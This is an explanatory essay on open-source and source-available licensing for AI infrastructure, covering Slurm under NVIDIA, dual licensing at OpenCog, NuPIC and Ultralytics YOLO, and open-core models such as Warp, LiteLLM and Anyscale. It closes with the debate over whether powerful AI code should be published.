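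Slurm's copyleft licence protects against the worst outcome, in which NVIDIA makes Slurm proprietary. Several organisations own the copyright in Slurm. Debian's copyright file for a 2026 release lists the University of California and Lawrence Livermore National Security along with SchedMD, and other files belong to Intel and to CEA, the French atomic energy commission. NVIDIA would need these owners' consent to relicense their parts, or would have to rewrite that code.

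But NVIDIA could favour its own chips without changing the licence. In the April 2026 report, five people from the AI industry and supercomputing, who had all worked with other makers' hardware, feared that NVIDIA would write Slurm updates for its own chips before writing them for chips from rivals such as AMD. One of them, an engineer, suggested comparing how quickly Slurm supports AMD's next chips with how quickly it supports NVIDIA's own networking products, as an early test. Several other experts weren't immediately worried, and some users hoped that NVIDIA's money would bring long-awaited updates. NVIDIA replied that it continues to provide improvements "for everyone".

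The people who worry often mention Bright Computing, a maker of cluster-management software that NVIDIA bought in 2022. The AI industry sources said the software now runs worse on other makers' chips unless users do extra work, which NVIDIA denied. Dominic Daninger of Nor-Tech, which builds systems with NVIDIA's products, told CRN's *Nvidia Bought Slurm's Creator* that the price had also risen sharply. Nor-Tech has mostly stopped using the software. Before the purchase, a licence typically cost hundreds of dollars a year per machine. NVIDIA later sold the successor only as part of a package costing $4,500 a year per GPU, though in 2025 it added a free, unsupported version for systems with up to eight GPUs. Another NVIDIA partner, Andy Lin of Mark III Systems, called the SchedMD purchase a "great move" and expected Slurm to stay open.

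Bright is only partly comparable to Slurm, because Bright's customers paid for licences that NVIDIA could reprice, whereas Slurm's users can keep running it for free. Slurm's closest equivalent to those licences is the support SchedMD sells to hundreds of customers. The GPL doesn't regulate the price or quality of that support.

Hamza Mian, a supercomputing consultant quoted in The Stack's *NVIDIA schlurps Slurm, snaffles SchedMD*, wanted Slurm to be able to save the state of running jobs and consolidate them on fewer machines, but expected NVIDIA to limit any such feature to its own GPUs. If NVIDIA ships the feature as part of Slurm, it must publish the source. AMD's engineers could then adapt it, though the GPL doesn't oblige NVIDIA to accept their changes into the official version. NVIDIA could also build the feature as a closed program that communicates with Slurm over the network, which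 would usually be allowed under the foundation's test.

In October, NVIDIA (2026) announced that the full Run:ai platform, its other workload manager, was available as open source. The November release of Slurm added the quantum plug-ins, which IQM and a partner company welcomed. Both are good signs for openness, but AMD can learn little from them. Quantum computers don't yet compete with GPUs for AI training, so supporting them costs NVIDIA no sales.

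Mian also thought that several large users already had "their fingers hovering over the fork button". A fork of Slurm would have one advantage over a fork of vLLM, because it could take in every later version that NVIDIA distributes, and NVIDIA couldn't ship a closed successor built on the other owners' code. It would still need developers who know Slurm well, and SchedMD's developers now work for NVIDIA. It would also need national laboratories, chip makers or cloud companies to pay for the work and agree on who decides what goes in. Slurm's users would have to set up a foundation and written rules for this, as vLLM already has, probably in a hurry and while keeping their supercomputers running.

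## One owner, two licences: OpenCog, Numenta and Ultralytics

A company that owns all the code in a copyleft program can publish it under the GPL or AGPL and also sell it on proprietary terms to customers who would rather not share their own code. Developers call this dual licensing. NVIDIA can't simply sell a closed version of Slurm this way, because other organisations own parts of the code. OpenCog, an early open platform for general AI, planned a version of dual licensing in 2008, and the computer-vision company Ultralytics uses it today.

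### How one program gets two licences

Suppose one company owns the inference server that the startup modified, and publishes it under the AGPL. The startup wants to keep its scheduler secret, but the AGPL would require it to offer the source to every API customer. It can buy a second licence for the same server from the owner, without that duty, and rely on that one instead. If it also wants to deliver closed copies to the bank, the paid licence has to allow that too.

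The free licence has to require something a company would pay to avoid, so hardly anyone could sell exceptions to MIT or Apache 2.0. The seller also needs the rights to all of the code, and a single outside contribution can leave it without them. If an outside engineer fixes a bug in the server and offers the fix under the AGPL, the owner can add it to the public version but can't sell the startup a closed version that includes it, because the engineer gave permission only on AGPL terms. The owner would have to leave the fix out, write its own, or ask the engineer for permission.

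To avoid this, owners ask contributors to sign an agreement before accepting any code. Some agreements transfer the copyright. Numenta, which builds software modelled on the brain's cortex, used one of these and became the sole owner of its NuPIC code. Other agreements let contributors keep the copyright but give the owner a licence broad enough to pass the code on under different terms. CiviCRM, a contact-management program for non-profits, chose this kind of agreement. Szotkowski (2008), in *Clarifying the licencing (dual licence core vs. contributions)*, explained that the project wanted to be able to change its terms without needing to "hunt down every copyright holder", and admitted that contributors had to trust it not to abuse the power.

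Ultralytics, which makes the YOLO models for finding objects in images, has contributors sign an agreement by posting a one-line comment. According to its contributor guide, the agreement allows the company to keep distributing the project under the AGPL, but contributors could allow that by submitting their code under the AGPL. Ultralytics needs wider rights because it also sells the code under an Enterprise License.

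### What the owner gains and contributors give up

Owners say that dual licensing pays for open work. *AlbumentationsX* (Iglovikov, 2025) explains that a popular image library moved away from the MIT licence because donations didn't sustainably fund the continuous work of fixing bugs, answering reports and keeping the library compatible. Numenta makes a similar case in *A Word on Licensing*. It was a privately funded company with a lot of money in its technology, and the AGPL let it share the work while "opening an avenue for monetization via commercial licenses".

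Dual licensing also deters free riding, because a company that builds on the code either shares its changes or pays. Apache 2.0 requires neither, which worried Hugging Face when it changed TGI's licence. But the owner can't charge for uses that the copyleft licence already allows, such as a lab's private changes to its scheduler. An owner who wants money from such companies has a reason to describe the free licence as stricter than it is.

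Contributors object that the owner holds them to terms it doesn't have to follow. An engineer who fixes a bug can use the software only under the AGPL, while the owner can sell the fix in a closed product and keep the money. Combining the AGPL with an agreement that lets the owner relicense contributions gives the owner a right that nobody else has. The same agreement adds little under Apache 2.0, because anyone can already put the code in a closed product.

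Contributors who leave and fork the public code still can't sell exceptions to its licence, so their fork needs another source of income. The owner, in turn, can't put the fork's improvements into its paid version unless the people who wrote them agree.

The owner can reply that contributors get a maintained program in return and that nobody makes them sign. If the owner writes nearly all the code, I think most outside engineers would consider this a fair trade for a small fix. The objection is harder to answer when outsiders wrote much of the program or joined because they thought they were building something shared.

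### The licence design for OpenCog

OpenCog aimed at artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Novamente, Ben Goertzel's AI software company, already had a proprietary system called the Novamente Cognition Engine. The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, announced in its *February 2008 Update* (2008) that it was sponsoring an open framework for the "collaborative development of beneficial" general AI. SIAI later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

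SIAI paid for a full-time engineer and a part-time developer, and Novamente contributed staff, according to OpenCog's *The Open Cognition Project*. That summer Google funded 11 students to work on OpenCog and a related project, as Google's *OpenCog and GSoC* (2008) reports. The program would soon combine code from a company, a charity and students, so the project had to decide who would own it.

An earlier plan was to release the framework under version 2 of the GPL. In April 2008 someone asked on the project's mailing list whether it would use version 3, and Linas Vepstas, one of the developers, replied that he thought the decision was David Hart's. In *OpenCog repositories*, Hart (2008) answered that it was complicated, set out what seemed to be the best option and asked for comments.

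The core would go under version 3 of the AGPL. The Free Software Foundation had published this licence less than five months earlier, on the day Smith (2007) announced it in *Free Software Foundation Releases GNU Affero General Public License Version 3*.

Hart also wanted the linking exception from GNU Classpath, a free version of Java's standard libraries. OpenCog's core was a shared knowledge database and a scheduler that ran plug-ins called MindAgents, each with its own algorithm for working on that knowledge. By the Free Software Foundation's test, plug-ins that share data structures with the main program are part of it, so every MindAgent would have come under the AGPL. The exception would let MindAgents under other licences, such as Apache 2.0, link to the core libraries. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Linking exception to AGPL 3.0* records another project's wording of such an exception, under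 which code combined with the program "is not for that reason alone subject to" the AGPL's requirements.

It isn't clear whether Hart meant to allow closed MindAgents. The Classpath exception permits modules on any terms, including proprietary ones. But Hart wrote that the project might later change the exception "to include new FOSS licenses" (free and open-source ones), which sounds as if the exception were a list of approved open licences.

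Outside contributors would sign an agreement modelled on the Apache Software Foundation's. They would keep their copyright but also give SIAI rights in the code, an arrangement Hart called "dual-copyright". SIAI could then change the linking exception, move the whole project to a future version 4 of the AGPL, or offer the core under "proprietary use licenses for Novamente LLC and other companies".

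This differs from ordinary dual licensing because Novamente, the company that wanted closed terms, would have had to ask a charity, SIAI, for them. That might have reassured contributors, but SIAI would have found it awkward to refuse a founding sponsor that supplied much of the staff. An outside student could still have used the code only under the AGPL.

### What the project adopted

Six weeks later, in *preparing to move opencog to public VCS* (2008), Hart told the developers that all the code was to be under AGPLv3. A licence file would contain the full text plus the Classpath exception, with the exact wording to be settled before release. One developer replied that the files he had created now carried the right licence. Open Hub's *OpenCog Framework*, a directory entry with code statistics from 2025, still lists the AGPL. The project describes its software as "typically AGPL and Apache2"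 in a passage quoted in P2P Foundation's *Open Cognition Project*.

The project did adopt the AGPL, but whether it followed the rest of the April plan is less certain. Hart did not mention a contributor agreement or proprietary licences in his instructions, and he divided the copyright. SIAI owned the recent work it had funded, and Novamente owned everything else. Neither could therefore license the whole core on closed terms without the other, though Novamente, as the owner, could still use its own old code however it liked. Hart's April message shows that the project considered selling or granting proprietary licences, but not that SIAI ever sold or granted any.

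The instructions also had two practical weaknesses. The notice for each file named version 3 of the AGPL without the common phrase "or any later version", so moving to version 4 would have needed the consent of every copyright holder. The notice also referred readers to the project's wiki for the exceptions. Wiki pages change, so a company relying on the exception to protect a closed MindAgent would have wanted to keep a copy of that page.

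### The missing-parts dispute

*OpenCog*, a 2009 article on AI for virtual worlds, says that much of the project's first code consisted of modified components from Novamente's proprietary engine. The project released parts of it gradually. A framework released this way can be nominally open while the parts that make it useful are still proprietary.

Kruel's *Ben Goertzel on Charity* reported that Goertzel would give $100,000 to OpenCog if he had to donate it to a charity. A would-be contributor replied on the forum LessWrong, about a year and a half after trying the code. He wrote that nobody could compile or run the public code because it lacked huge components that were proprietary parts of Novamente's system, and he accused Goertzel of withholding them until somebody paid for them.

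One of OpenCog's leaders called the accusations "spurious and bizzare". He said that the project's wiki gave detailed instructions for compiling the code and that the team had released all the major features as it ported and cleaned them up during 2008 and 2009. Novamente had built some other features in a hurry for commercial contracts, and rewriting those was easier than cleaning them up. Additions from closed projects had continued, but the core had never needed them to compile and work. Another member said that OpenCog needed no proprietary add-ons and was already cleaner than the Novamente code it grew from. People were using it to run a virtual pet and to control a Nao robot in a Chinese laboratory, though he admitted that the programming interface was "really tough to understand and use".

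The critic then explained that he had downloaded the code in November 2009. Most of it had looked empty, and according to its comments, pieces were missing because Novamente hadn't released them yet. He accepted that things might have improved a lot since then. He hadn't asked for help on the mailing list, partly because he expected insiders to have unreleased code that made their versions work. Both sides apologised for their tone.

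The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. A core can compile while many of the modules around it are stubs, and a newcomer who sees stubs and a failed build may well conclude that somebody is withholding the real program. Goertzel wrote in *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010) that about 40% of the design existed as code, and that what suited Novamente's projects had largely determined which 40%. This supports the critic's impression that Novamente's business decided what outsiders got, but not the claim that Novamente withheld finished parts, because the simplest explanation for a missing part is that nobody had written it yet.

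The dispute suggests testing whether the open part of any project with a commercial owner builds and does useful work alone. Someone with no connection to the owner would follow the public instructions on a clean machine, without an account, key or private module from the company, and then try to finish a real task. Reading the licence isn't enough. The AGPL, for example, requires people who distribute a program to supply the source for what they distribute, but it doesn't require an owner to publish a module that it never released. The tester also has to name the version, since the November 2009 code might fail and the 2011 code might pass.

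The test also distinguishes between parts a company leaves out of its own software and closed parts that belong to others. PyTorch needs NVIDIA's closed libraries to run fast on NVIDIA's chips, but it passes because it builds without them.

By 2026 OpenCog was describing its core database as active, stable and supported. It listed several early subsystems, including MOSES, a program-learning system that once ran on its own, among its "fossils", experiments that taught the developers something but proved unworkable. The project offers companies paid support and custom work, with Vepstas as the contact, but commercial projects built on OpenCog "don't pay the bills", according to the same page. Open Hub rated OpenCog's activity as very low in the year to August 2025.

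### NuPIC, from the GPL to the AGPL

Numenta did offer its own software, NuPIC, under two licences. The public version was under GPLv3, and companies that wanted to build closed products could buy a commercial licence. NuPIC implemented hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a theory of how the cortex learns sequences, and companies used it for prediction and for spotting anomalies in data.

In 2015 Numenta's chief executive, Donna Dubinsky, told the community that cloud developers were comfortable using the GPL version without sharing their source, which the GPL permits. She said this wasn't in the spirit of the original choice of licence and proposed moving to AGPLv3, which would also make it clearer that a closed cloud product needed a commercial licence.

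Dubinsky described the AGPL as treating cloud use as a distribution, which isn't quite right. Under the licence, letting people use a program over a network without transferring a copy still isn't conveying it. Section 13 adds a separate duty, but a cloud company running NuPIC unchanged would have had a decent argument that this duty didn't apply.

One developer on the mailing list said he would probably avoid the new version "like the plague" or "try to get crafty", perhaps by running NuPIC in the background in batches and giving customers only the results, so that they never interacted with it. He also said a startup testing a first product shouldn't have to negotiate a licence before it knew whether anyone wanted it. Another member suggested a standard free licence for the first 12 months. Numenta later said its licences for trying out an idea were typically free.

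Someone else asked whether contributors could choose to stay with the GPL. Numenta's community manager said no, because every contributor had signed over their copyright and the company could change the licence without a vote. He added that the company cared what contributors thought. The versions already published stayed under the GPL.

The community later made a fork, htm.core, which ran on Python 3, while NuPIC ran only on Python 2. The fork's contributors had not signed an agreement. A Numenta employee first said that companies could use the fork in closed products if they bought a patent licence from Numenta. After a contributor objected, the employee withdrew this and said that htm.core was "simply AGPL". Numenta owned the patents and the original code, but not the code that the fork's developers had added.

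Numenta's patents could restrict software that copyleft doesn't cover. A program written from scratch from Numenta's research papers copies none of its code, so its author can choose any licence, but a company selling it might still need permission to use the patented method. AGPL users were better protected, because section 11 of the licence includes a patent grant from each contributor.

Numenta eventually stopped selling licences for using NuPIC in closed products, saying that the work was many years old and that it no longer maintained it. Existing customers kept their contractual rights, but only Numenta can start selling new licences again. NuPIC passed the test of building and working alone, but by then the open part needed a version of Python that was about to lose support. Outsiders fixed that, as the AGPL allowed.

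### AlbumentationsX and the old MIT version

Albumentations makes altered copies of training images, for example by cropping or rotating them, to give vision models more varied training data. Its last MIT release came out on 27 May 2025. Less than a month later, Iglovikov started AlbumentationsX, which continues the library under two licences, the AGPL and a commercial one. The old repository was archived in July.

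Moving from MIT to dual licensing is much easier than leaving the GPL. The MIT licence already lets anyone use the code in a product under other terms, so Iglovikov didn't need earlier contributors to agree, as long as he kept their notices in place. But if someone submits new code to AlbumentationsX under the AGPL alone, the project's owner can't include that code in a commercial licence without further permission.

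Iglovikov acknowledges that anyone may instead keep using the last MIT release or fork it, but that release gets no more bug fixes or security work. The paid licence lists the companies, products and deployments it covers, so a customer whose product changes may need a new agreement.

### Ultralytics against the text of the AGPL

Ultralytics offers the same kind of choice for YOLO, but it describes the free option very differently. On its licensing page, Ultralytics says a company needs the Enterprise License unless it publishes its entire project, even if it uses YOLO only internally or for research, or trains its own model from scratch. Its contributor guide lists what "the entire project" includes.

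These statements go further than the licence in several places. The section numbers below refer to the AGPL's text, by the Free Software Foundation.

| What Ultralytics says people must do | What the AGPL requires |
| --- | --- |
| Publish internal tools and research projects, or pay | Section 2 lets people make and run modified versions without conditions if they don't pass on copies. Section 13 still applies if others use a modified version over a network. |
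| Make the source public, because giving it to one customer isn't enough | Sections 5 and 6 require source and licence terms for those who receive a copy. Section 13 requires an offer to remote users. Neither group has to be the public. |
| Publish the whole application, including front end and back end | Section 5 covers the whole of a work based on the program, but exempts separate and independent works that merely travel with it. |
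| Treat every trained model as covered | Section 2 covers a program's output only if the output's own content makes it a covered work. |
| Publish training data if retraining needs it and the data can be shared | Section 1 requires the source needed to build, run and modify the program. It doesn't mention training data. |

In *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, a thread on Ultralytics' forum, a developer planned to install a YOLO system on a client's machines and give the client the full source code under the AGPL. One reply said this wouldn't be enough because the source had to be public, and a second said the work should be public from the outset. The AGPL requires neither, and the developer's plan would comply with it.

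Ultralytics has a stronger claim in other cases. A company that edits the YOLO code and sells access to the result has to offer its users the source. A company that ships a closed product that loads YOLO into its own process would probably break the AGPL, at least on the Free Software Foundation's view of linking.

The hardest case is a closed web service that imports YOLO unchanged. The library is an exact copy, so section 13 wouldn't seem to apply. But section 0 defines modifying a work as copying from or adapting it in a way that needs copyright permission, other than making an exact copy. Ultralytics could argue that the whole service is a new work based on YOLO, and therefore a modified version. The company running the service would answer that it wrote an independent program that calls a library. Iglovikov warns against turning section 13 into a claim about "every unmodified library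 behind every web service", but also says that a Python import doesn't settle the question.

How a company trained its model weights affects whether the AGPL covers them, although Ultralytics treats all weights alike. Weights trained from scratch on the company's own images are the output of a program and contain none of its code, so only an unusual argument would make them a covered work. If the company starts from Ultralytics' published weights and trains them further, it has adapted a file licensed under the AGPL. That gives Ultralytics a real claim if copyright protects weights, which is doubtful. Even then, purely private use of the new weights would trigger no duty to share.

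Iglovikov sells the same kind of exception as Ultralytics and would also earn more if companies read the AGPL broadly. Yet AlbumentationsX says that the licence doesn't require payment for every proprietary, internal or production use, and that it doesn't automatically cover a model's weights. This narrower reading is closer to the licence's text. Choose License's *GNU Affero General Public License v3.0*, a plain summary for developers, likewise lists commercial and private use as permitted.

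Ultralytics calls its list "guidance", which can't add duties to the AGPL. But Ultralytics could sue, so a cautious company may prefer paying to arguing. Some companies will pay to be certain they are free of duties that the AGPL never imposed on them. The Enterprise License has an annual fee and grants rights only for the licence term, so a customer who stops paying would probably have to meet the AGPL's conditions or replace YOLO.

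YOLO's free version builds and works on its own. Developers can train and run the models without an account, and the two licences mostly cover the same software. That overlap may soon shrink slightly. Ultralytics' comparison of the licences lists larger models, trained on its own dataset of a million images, as "coming soon" for Enterprise customers only.

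## A free core with paid or restricted parts

Ultralytics gives its code away and sells exceptions to the licence. Other companies publish part of a product and keep the rest closed, or publish everything under terms that forbid competitors from selling it. They argue that shared infrastructure needs steady money because someone has to fix bugs and support new chips for years after the interesting work is done. If anyone may sell all the code, a cloud provider with far more customers can host it and take most of the revenue.

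Elastic, which makes the search engine Elasticsearch, said it left the Apache licence to stop cloud companies from offering its products as a service "without contributing back". Fair Source's *FSL*, a guide to a licence that the software company Sentry wrote, compares such companies to people who use a public road without paying for it. The comparison is only partly right, because copying code doesn't wear it out the way traffic wears out a road. The real risk is that nobody pays the people who maintain the code.

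Anyscale was founded by the creators of Ray, which Google, Amazon and Databricks already let customers run on their platforms. Anyscale co-founder Robert Nishihara told the news site Runtime that a company whose main value is managing an open-source project may have to protect itself through licensing, but that "even that is not that strong of a defense". The company therefore leaves Ray under Apache 2.0 and charges for a better version of it.

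### A closed platform above an open client

On 28 April Warp (2026) published its terminal's source code, mostly under AGPLv3, but kept the software that sits above the terminal closed. According to FOSS Force, a news site about free software, the closed products include Warp's agent platform, Oz, and Warp Drive, which stores commands and notes that users share.

Lloyd, Warp's chief executive, said the company opened the client because it can't match its richer competitors on price and hopes that outsiders will help it build a better product. Agents do most of the coding, and contributors supply ideas and check the results. Contributors may use any coding agent, but Warp would prefer them to use Oz, its closed platform, so work on the open code also promotes Oz.

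An outsider can fork the client and run it as an ordinary terminal, as many developers already do. Copyleft makes it hard for a competitor to sell a closed version. Outsiders can't take over Oz, however. Companies on Warp's Enterprise plan may run the agents on their own machines, but Warp's *Self-hosting overview* says Oz still needs Warp's servers to track the work. The records sent there include the contents of files the agents read, according to Warp's *Security and networking*. Customers can use Claude Code or Codex instead of Warp's own agent, and those two send their requests directly to Anthropic and OpenAI. A customer who leaves Warp entirely has to buy or write a coordinator to replace Oz.

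Warp's annual recurring revenue grew 35-fold last year, according to OpenAI, which sponsors Warp's open repository. The client was closed throughout 2025, so that growth shows that customers will pay Warp but not that opening the client helped.

### A paid folder beside MIT code

According to LiteLLM, its paid code sits in a separate folder, but free and paying users run the same program, and a licence key turns on the paid features. These include audit logs, finer control over what each administrator can do, and single sign-on for more than five users. The company aims the paid version at organisations with at least 100 users or ten AI applications in production.

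ScanCode LicenseDB's *BerriAI Enterprise license 2024* reproduces the terms for the folder. Anyone may copy and modify the code for development and testing, but using it in production requires a subscription with enough user seats. BerriAI also keeps all rights to other people's modifications, so an engineer who fixes a bug in the paid code doesn't own the fix and still needs a subscription to use it in production.

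Most of the gateway's code is outside the folder, though, and all of that code is under the MIT licence. A competitor could fork it, write its own audit log from scratch and sell the result. If some of the code that checks for a licence key is outside the folder, the MIT licence also lets people delete the check.

### A closed engine inside Ray's interface

Anyscale describes its Runtime as "the proprietary version of Ray". It accepts the same commands as the open version, so a team can move a program from one to the other without rewriting it. The closed version adds job-level checkpointing, which lets a data-processing job continue after a crash. It also resumes training from the exact data sample where it stopped, and adds or removes machines during a run.

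These features matter most on very large jobs. Nishihara described customers who run jobs on thousands of NVIDIA GPUs for four weeks at a time and might lose a run five days in. A team on open-source Ray can save its model at intervals, but has to build some of the recovery process itself.

Anyscale also says that its version is much faster. Liaw and Wang (2025), in *Announcing Anyscale Runtime for Faster, Cheaper and More Resilient AI*, compared the two on benchmarks that Anyscale chose, and the company published the code so that others can repeat the tests. Processing about 10 terabytes of images took 431 seconds on the Runtime and 772 on open-source Ray, with the same number of machines. When the number of machines could change during the run, the job cost $23 instead of $142. For structured data, the announcement's summary gives a 2.5-fold speed-up, but its detailed figures, 99 seconds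 against about 913, imply a ninefold one.

The company promises "no lock-in", and customers can move their code back to open-source Ray. But a customer who budgeted for the $23 job would then have to pay $142, if those figures hold for its work.

Other companies can host Ray in place of Anyscale. Databricks' *Ray on AI Runtime* offers to run existing Ray programs through the standard interfaces. Competitors can't copy Anyscale's closed engine, but Apache 2.0 lets them write their own improvements and keep those closed too. Google Cloud chose to work with Anyscale and integrated its engine, then called RayTurbo, with Google's container management service. Google's choice supports Nishihara's view that a better closed engine protects a company more than a restrictive licence would, at least while the engine stays ahead.

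### Closed libraries below open frameworks

CUDA, the closed layer beneath PyTorch, belongs to a separate company, NVIDIA, which wrote it to make its chips useful and earns its money from the chips. PyTorch's developers did not keep CUDA closed to fund PyTorch.

NVIDIA allows developers to use the CUDA toolkit to build software under approved open-source licences, and lists the files they may ship with it, including the CUDA runtime and several maths libraries. The software must add substantial functions of its own, and nobody may distribute the toolkit as a separate product. These terms suit permissively licensed frameworks like PyTorch, but someone who distributes a GPL framework linked to CUDA might owe users CUDA source code that NVIDIA doesn't provide. The framework's owners could avoid the problem by adding an exception to the licence that permits linking to CUDA.

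Outsiders can replace all the software that runs on top of CUDA, and can often replace CUDA itself by switching to another company's chips. AMD's ROCm and Intel's oneAPI do similar work to CUDA (TechPowerUp, 2024), and PyTorch runs on both companies' GPUs. A lab that uses only PyTorch's standard operations may have little code to rewrite, but one that has written its own fast CUDA routines has to port and tune them again.

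Translation tools such as ZLUDA let programs already compiled for NVIDIA's chips run on other chips. Tom's Hardware found that the terms installed with CUDA 11.6 and later ban decompiling the toolkit's output, and thought NVIDIA had aimed the ban at ZLUDA and some Chinese chip makers. Developers who have their own source code can still compile it with AMD's tools, because that doesn't involve decompiling anything NVIDIA's tools produced.

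### Source-available licences

A company can also publish all of its code but restrict who may sell it. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, started under a permissive BSD licence, moved to the Business Source License (BSL) and then wrote the Functional Source License (FSL) (Whitacre and Zee, *Fair Source Software in the AI age*, 2026).

The table compares the *Business Source License 1.1*, the *Functional Source License, Version 1.1, ALv2 Future License* and the *Elastic License 2.0*. SPDX, a standard catalogue of software licences, has their full texts.

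| Licence | What needs the owner's permission | When a version becomes open source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Business Source License | Production use, unless the owner has granted it in advance | On a date the owner sets, at most four years after release |
| Functional Source License | Offering the software in a commercial product or service that replaces it, replaces another of the owner's products built on it, or does much the same thing | Two years after release |
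| Elastic License | Hosting it for others in a way that gives them a substantial set of its features; getting round the licence key | Never |

All three let people read, modify and pass on the code, and none requires them to publish their changes.

MariaDB, the database company that wrote the BSL, presents it as an alternative to closed source and open core. The owner of a BSL program can allow some production use through an "Additional Use Grant", or write "None" there. MariaDB's own grant covers applications that use fewer than three server instances in production, according to the licence-compliance company FOSSA. Sentry objected that the BSL meant something different at each company that used it, InfoQ (2023) reports. A lawyer who has approved one BSL program still has to read the grant for the next one.

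The FSL has no such blank and always allows internal use, non-commercial research and non-commercial education. Each version, and even each saved change that the owner publishes, becomes open source two years after publication, so the open version is always about two years behind. The FSL variant that SPDX lists changes to Apache 2.0, and another variant changes to MIT.

### The startup under each licence

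Under the BSL with no additional grant, the startup may build and test its rewritten scheduler, but it has to buy a licence before it sells API access to its first customer. Under a grant like MariaDB's, it could start with two servers without buying one, which might be enough for a trial but not for a business. If it breaks the terms, it loses its rights to every version of the server software under that licence.

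Under the FSL the startup probably can't sell the API without a separate agreement, because customers would pay it to run models, which is what the original server does. The licence covers commercial services as well as products, so it applies even if customers receive only text and not the software. A company that used the same server inside a tool for checking tax returns would have a much better case that the licence allows its use, because its product does something else.

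Elastic makes a similar distinction using the example of a website for cat pictures. The site may use Elasticsearch for its search box, but a company may not sell direct access to substantial portions of Elasticsearch's own interfaces. The tax tool looks like the search box, while an API that passes prompts to the inference server and returns the answers looks more like selling direct access. A startup that misjudges this and breaks the licence gets it back if it stops within 30 days of a notice from the owner.

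For the bank, the Elastic License is the most permissive of the three. The startup may give the bank a modified copy to run on its own machines, because nobody is offering it to others as a hosted service. The startup must pass on the licence terms, state that it changed the software and leave any licence key intact. The BSL also lets the startup hand over a modified copy, but the bank needs its own right to use it in production. The FSL doesn't let the startup sell the modified server as a product, because that would compete with the original. The bank could still download the server itself and hire the startup to install and adapt it, because the FSL specifically allows professional services for other licensees.

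In all three cases the startup may keep the scheduler's source secret, and the licence doesn't cover its separate billing system. The startup could also wait for the code to become open source, but that is a poor option for AI infrastructure. vLLM isn't four years old yet, so a BSL inference server released when vLLM appeared could still be closed to competitors today. A two-year-old FSL server would lack support for models and chips released since, and the startup would have to find and fix its security holes itself.

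Hosting companies already deal with this problem for databases. Upsun, for example, offers Elasticsearch versions from before 7.10 at no extra charge, although Elastic stopped supporting them years ago. It charges extra for versions 7.17 and 8.5, which came out after Elastic changed its licence. Customers who don't pay extra are left with the old versions, which is roughly what Elastic intended.

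### Objections to holding code back

Critics of open core expect useful features to end up increasingly in the paid version. The company decides where each new feature goes, and it earns more from the ones that customers can't do without. LiteLLM's paid features partly support this criticism. Besides audit logs, they include automatic replacement of access keys and seven built-in connections to guardrails, which filter what goes into or comes out of a model. One of them hides passwords and other secrets, a protection that small organisations also need but are the least able to pay for.

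LiteLLM's free version lets users write their own guardrails and includes a connection to Presidio, a tool for masking personal data. A list of today's paid features doesn't show whether any of them used to be free, so checking that would mean comparing lists from several years. Some code has moved the other way, as Warp's client did this spring and NVIDIA's Run:ai did in October.

Sentry deals with drift by having no paid folder. Under the FSL, customers can read and run every feature immediately, and each feature becomes open source after two years. Until then, nobody may use it to compete with the owner. Competitors can sell the free part of an open core immediately, so users who mainly want a choice of suppliers may be better off with an open core.

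The company may also refuse outside patches that compete with its paid features. If someone wrote a good free audit log for LiteLLM, customers would have less reason to subscribe to BerriAI's paid version. Contributors to the paid folder of LLM Gateway, a similar product, need its company's prior approval. Warp invites outsiders to write code for requests that it has already marked as ready. These are ordinary rules for projects with limited time to review code, and they don't show that either company has rejected a patch to protect its sales. FOSS Force thinks Lloyd is in a difficult position because Warp needs outside contributors, who will probably want features that don't depend on Oz.

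Contributors whose patch is rejected can put it in a fork, but they then have to keep the fork up to date. They have more protection when the company doesn't own the project. Ray belongs to a foundation, so Anyscale can't use ownership of the code to refuse a patch. Anyscale's employees still have a lot of influence. Its chief executive said that most of Ray's developers worked in the company's building.

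The last complaint is about the word "open". FOSS Force uses "fauxpen" for projects that only look open. In August Warp (2026) advertised a new product, Warp Factories, as "Open, Flexible Infrastructure", although It's FOSS had pointed out that Oz isn't open source. Warp promises customers that they can use any model and any coding agent. That is a real freedom, but buyers could easily mistake it for the freedom to read, change and run the platform.

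Sentry avoids the problem by calling its licence "Fair Source", and SPDX notes that the BSL "is not an Open Source license". Warp's defenders can point out that Lloyd's announcement specified the client. In *Open sourcing Warp and business model*, a GitHub discussion from before the release, one participant wanted to be able to fix security holes and keep the program alive if the company dropped it, but found a proprietary server "completely reasonable". The AGPL lets users do both with the client. If Warp shut down Oz, Oz's customers would have no code to keep running.

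## The safety dispute over publishing powerful AI code

Warp's critics wanted the company to publish more of its code, but some people who worry about AI safety want the developers of the most powerful systems to publish less. They object to giving everyone a copy because anyone with a program's source code can run it as well as read it. They don't oppose open licences in general.

The dispute began over artificial general intelligence, when nobody was close to building it. It now also covers model weights and AI agents that can break into computers.

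### The case for publishing

In *Open Source AI* (2008), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued that people who design extremely capable AI will make decisions on behalf of everyone, as legislators do for voters and directors do for shareholders. Anyone who acts for others may be tempted to serve themselves, especially when the stakes are high. Voters and shareholders can catch this only if they can see what their representatives do. Hibbard concluded that law and public opinion should treat AI designers as agents of humanity, and that this requires an open design.

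Hibbard's other main premise is that publication helps people find mistakes. If nobody can prove that an AI will stay friendly to people as it changes, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to look for flaws in it. Publication would help even with a proof, because proofs often contain errors and someone must check that the program meets the proof's assumptions.

Goertzel and Pitt, who were both working on OpenCog at the time, argued in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) that secrecy doesn't work well either. A closed group can lose control of its work if someone corrupts its leaders, an outside party uses force, or a member defects for money, for power or after a quarrel. Goertzel and Pitt also distrusted elites who claim to know what is best for everyone, "even if they are genuine saints".

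They called their preference for openness an intuition, not something they had proved, and accepted that terrorists could fork an open project and build something destructive. They were slightly reassured that terrorist groups had made little use of dangerous knowledge already in public, apparently because people who join such groups usually can't turn published research into working systems. They added that nobody could measure how much protection this gave. It probably gives less now, because coding agents can supply much of the engineering skill those groups lacked.

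Other supporters rely less on the argument about leaks. In November 2024 Mozilla and Columbia University brought together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) report the results in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. They say that openness lets outsiders examine AI systems, and that developers who control their own safety tools face less risk when a supplier unexpectedly changes a model. They also cite CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, which says security specialists generally think that publishing security tools helps defenders more than attackers, who often get the tools anyway. The group included people from Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face, which all publish models, but it admitted large gaps, such as still-weak defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an AI agent reads.

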